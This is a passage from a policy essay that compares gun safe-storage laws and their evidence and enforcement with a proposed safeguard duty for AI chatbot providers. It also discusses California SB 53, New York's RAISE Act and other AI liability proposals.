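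But the same study also found 9% fewer adolescent suicides by other means, which a gun lock should hardly affect. *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* (MacAllister, Miller and Swanson, 2025) treated that 9% as a sign of bias and corrected for it. The estimated reduction in adolescent firearm suicides fell from 13% to 5%, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 7% increase. Using adult firearm suicides as the comparison instead gave an estimated reduction of 8%. The laws may well prevent some suicides, but probably fewer than the 13% estimate implied.

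The evidence on accidents is less clear than one might hope. Boston Children's Hospital's *Child access prevention laws spare gun deaths in children* describes a 26-year study that found 13% fewer firearm deaths among children under 15 in states with these laws. Giffords gives a breakdown for the same age group: 15% fewer homicides, 12% fewer suicides and 13% fewer accidental deaths. A lock should stop a curious toddler more often than a person set on killing, so the similar figures are a reason for some caution.

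School shootings are too rare for this kind of research. Napoletano reports that RAND found at least limited evidence of an effect on mass shootings for only a few policies, such as permit requirements and bans on large magazines. Nobody has therefore shown that storage laws prevent school shootings like the one for which the Crumbleys went to prison.

There is also some doubt about whether the laws change how owners store their guns. MacAllister and colleagues cite survey research in which about half of gun owners did not know whether their state had such a law, and owners in states with one were no more likely to lock up their guns. In *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,264 owners and found a difference in storage only for the strictest laws, after adjusting for other characteristics. According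 to Napoletano, RAND's evidence is strongest for laws aimed at careless storage itself, rather than those that punish only after the fact. These findings favour laws that apply before any harm occurs, though states with strict laws may simply have more cautious owners.

### How often prosecutors use the laws

Storage charges are much more routine than homicide charges against parents, but they are far from automatic. The Trace (2018) cites a USA Today investigation of 152 gun accidents involving children in 2015 and 2016, 72 of which led to prosecutions. Police and prosecutors were reluctant to charge people who had not pulled the trigger.

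Everytown's *Holding Gun Owners Accountable* examined accidental shootings by children in Michigan from the day the state's safe-storage law took effect to the end of 2025. News reports showed that prosecutors had used the law in 23 of the 34 shootings. The true number may be higher, because Everytown found no coverage of the charging decision in eight shootings. Prosecutors charged 28 people, 22 of whom had pleaded guilty or no contest by the end of January 2026. None of the cases went to a jury. Most of the people whose sentences were public received probation, and only two went to prison.

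In one of the dismissed cases, a 13-year-old in Saginaw County slipped on ice and shot himself. Witnesses testified that the gun had been in a locked safe until his adult sister took it out with a key, and prosecutors soon dropped the charge against his mother. She had done what the law required, so her son's injury did not make her criminally liable.

Everytown also emphasises that accidental shootings by children in Michigan fell from 25 in 2024 to ten in 2025. This is weak evidence that the law works, because 24 of the 25 shootings in 2024 happened after it took effect. 2024 was also a record year, well above the long-run average of 16, so a fall was likely even without the law.

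Prosecutors still have discretion under a written rule. Such shootings occurred in 13 counties, and prosecutors appear to have charged someone in every case in only five of them. Twenty of the 28 people charged were Black, though Everytown warns that it had too little information about the other incidents to draw conclusions about bias.

### A draft duty for AI providers

A law of this kind for AI might contain the following rules. The figures are only illustrations.

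1. Covered systems: any chatbot or agent that a company runs for more than a million monthly users, and any model that an official test has found capable of giving serious help with a mass killing or a major cyberattack.
2. Required safeguards: the company must
   - check conversations for planned violence with a filter that has passed a published test;
   - lock a flagged account until a trained employee has read the conversation, which must happen within 24 hours;
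   - use the identity information it holds to keep out people it has banned for violence;
   - call the police if the employee concludes that the user probably intends to hurt someone;
   - encrypt the files of covered models and restrict who can copy them.
3. Trigger: the company breaks the law when it runs a covered system without one of the safeguards that apply to it, even if nobody gets hurt.
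4. State of mind: the company knew, or should have known, that the safeguard was missing or not working. It need not have known anything about a particular user.
5. Defence: a company whose safeguards were all working is not liable under this law for what a user did.
6. Penalty: a daily fine based on revenue, with a larger one if the missing safeguard contributed to an injury. Only a manager who knowingly switched off a safeguard commits a crime.

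The trigger resembles California's gun law, and the rising fines resemble those in Illinois. There is no equivalent, however, of the condition in Michigan's law that an owner has to lock up a gun only if a minor is likely to be around. A similar condition for AI would always be met, because a service with many millions of users always has some dangerous ones.

Gun laws can also use age to define who must be kept from guns, which would not work for the adults in the chatbot cases. A closer parallel is the rule in 11 states, by Everytown's count, that owners must also keep guns from other people who may not legally have them. For an AI company, the equivalent of such a person is a user it has already banned.

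The draft would address the incentive not to look for dangerous users. Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the event is "in certain respects perverse" because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers do this work. Under the draft, a company that switched off its filter would immediately break the law, regardless of what it knew about its users.

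### The draft applied to a hosted chatbot

In June 2025, OpenAI's filter flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, employees read the conversations, and the company banned the user. According to press reports, some reviewers thought the danger was imminent, but the company's leaders disagreed. Under the draft, the employee's conclusion determines whether the company must call the police, so if those reports are right, OpenAI would probably have broken the law by not calling. If the draft had said "if the company concludes", OpenAI could have legally done what it did.

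Legislators would have to choose between those wordings. Leaving the decision to employees would prevent executives from overruling a warning to protect the company's image, but it would also remove a check on employees who are too easily alarmed. With either wording, everyone would know beforehand who had to decide.

The second account is a harder case, because if OpenAI's system for recognising banned users was working properly but missed her, the company would have a defence, as the mother in Saginaw County did.

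In the Florida case, OpenAI could have complied fully with a law modeled on safe-storage laws and two people would still have died, unless the complete logs contain something more alarming than the known questions.

The defence should probably not block civil suits, because a company that passed every official test might still have been careless in a way the tests did not cover. In Massachusetts, Giffords notes, breaking the storage law can serve as evidence of reckless conduct in a civil or criminal trial if a minor uses the gun to hurt someone. A similar rule in an AI law would also help a manslaughter prosecutor, who could point to a written duty, and it would weaken a company's complaint that it had no fair warning.

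### The draft applied to an open-weight release

An open-weight provider could not apply most of the draft's safeguards after release. Requiring them for every copy would in effect ban open-weight releases, but exempting such releases entirely would let a company escape the law by publishing its model.

Gun law offers one way to divide safety duties between an AI model's provider and its host. According to Giffords, federal law requires a dealer to supply a safety device with each handgun but does not require the buyer to use it. State storage laws then require whoever keeps the gun to use a lock. An AI law could likewise require an open-weight provider to test its model before release and publish a working filter with it, and require any company that later hosts the model for the public to run the filter and review what it flags.

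This would usefully cover a business that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model, but it would not stop a man who runs the model on his own computer to plan a crime, because he would leave the filter out. Gun storage laws similarly do not protect anyone from an owner who intends to shoot people himself. If a model is dangerous enough, the only effective safeguard is not to publish it. A legislature could forbid publishing any model that scores above a certain level on the official test, but that is much closer to licensing than to a storage law.

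### The missing lock

The draft's greatest weakness is the phrase "a filter that has passed a published test". A trigger lock is cheap and works much the same way on almost any gun. California's justice department certifies safety devices, and an officer can see whether one was on the gun. A filter that has passed its test, unlike a certified lock, can stop working when someone on the internet finds a new way to phrase a request.

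AI filters have none of these advantages. A filter that passes an official test in January could be ineffective by June, so the test would need frequent updates. Part of it would also have to stay secret so that companies could not train their filters to pass it.

Gun locks are also imperfect. MacAllister and colleagues cite a study in which nearly a quarter of adolescents whose parents locked up every gun could still get a loaded one within five minutes. Lawmakers still require locks because locks are inexpensive and probably prevent some deaths. An imperfect AI safeguard could be worth requiring for the same reason, if it did not burden innocent users too much.

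Some duties in the draft resemble a gun-lock requirement more closely than others. A regulator can check fairly easily whether an employee read a flagged conversation within 24 hours, whether the account stayed locked until then, and whether the company encrypted its model files. I would start a real law with duties of this kind and leave filter performance to a regulator that can revise its tests. Companies could still satisfy the letter of the law with hurried reviewers and a filter that flags almost nothing.

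However, AI laws could be easier to enforce than safe-storage laws. Police cannot routinely search homes for unlocked guns, so most storage cases begin after a child has fired one. A regulator could test a public chatbot from its own office at any time.

### What legislators have passed and proposed

By coincidence, California's new gun-storage law and its main AI safety law are both called SB 53, and both took effect on January 1, 2026. The AI law applies to developers of the most powerful models and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft, which is the law's closest equivalent to a gun-storage requirement. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

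SB 53 resembles a storage law because a company can break it before anyone is hurt. But the company chooses its own safeguards, as if gun owners wrote their own storage plans and the state punished them only for departing from those plans. The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a user who plans to shoot a few people at a school is outside its main purpose.

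New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have applied before any harm occurred, but a company could not have known in advance exactly what it required. In that respect, it was more like ordinary negligence than a storage law.

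Florida's proposal, by contrast, would penalize companies after a crime has happened. Attorney General Uthmeier, whose office is also conducting the criminal investigation of OpenAI, wants penalties for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity", in Law360's summary. Public descriptions of the proposal do not list precautions that would protect a company from those penalties. It is therefore closer to the parents' prosecutions than to a storage law, and prosecutors and companies would still have to argue about what it means for software to take part in a crime. The proposal is not yet law, and Florida's next regular legislative session begins in March 2027.

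The most specific list of precautions comes from prosecutors rather than legislators. On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letter, including all five New York City district attorneys. They want chatbots to refuse to help with, for example, untraceable guns and illegal modifications. If a user interested in guns also shows violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a crisis mode that the user cannot end by claiming to be role-playing. They also want people to review high-risk conversations and companies to refer serious threats to the police or crisis teams, and they ask for regular audits of published firearm policies.

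Several of these requests match the draft, but the letters have no legal force. DeepSeek, another recipient, could adopt every request in its own app without affecting the copies of its models that people have downloaded. The letters may still matter in court. A company that ignores them will have trouble claiming later that nobody had warned it about gun violence, although the warning gives it only general knowledge of the risk.

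Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada does not appear to have passed a law requiring AI companies to report threats. A statute could make OpenAI's promises to the Canadian minister binding and apply them to its competitors.

Other bills would protect providers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical documents. It does not appear to have passed, and it would not have helped OpenAI in the shooting cases, because the users were not professionals serving clients. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, originally offered developers a defence in injury suits if an approved private body had certified their models. It stalled in the legislature.

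SB 813 was closer to a storage law than the RISE Act is, because a developer would have had to meet someone else's safety standard to get the defence. Under the RISE Act, much of what a developer would have to do for protection is publish the right documents. In Michigan, disclosing that a gun is unlocked does not protect its owner from a charge.
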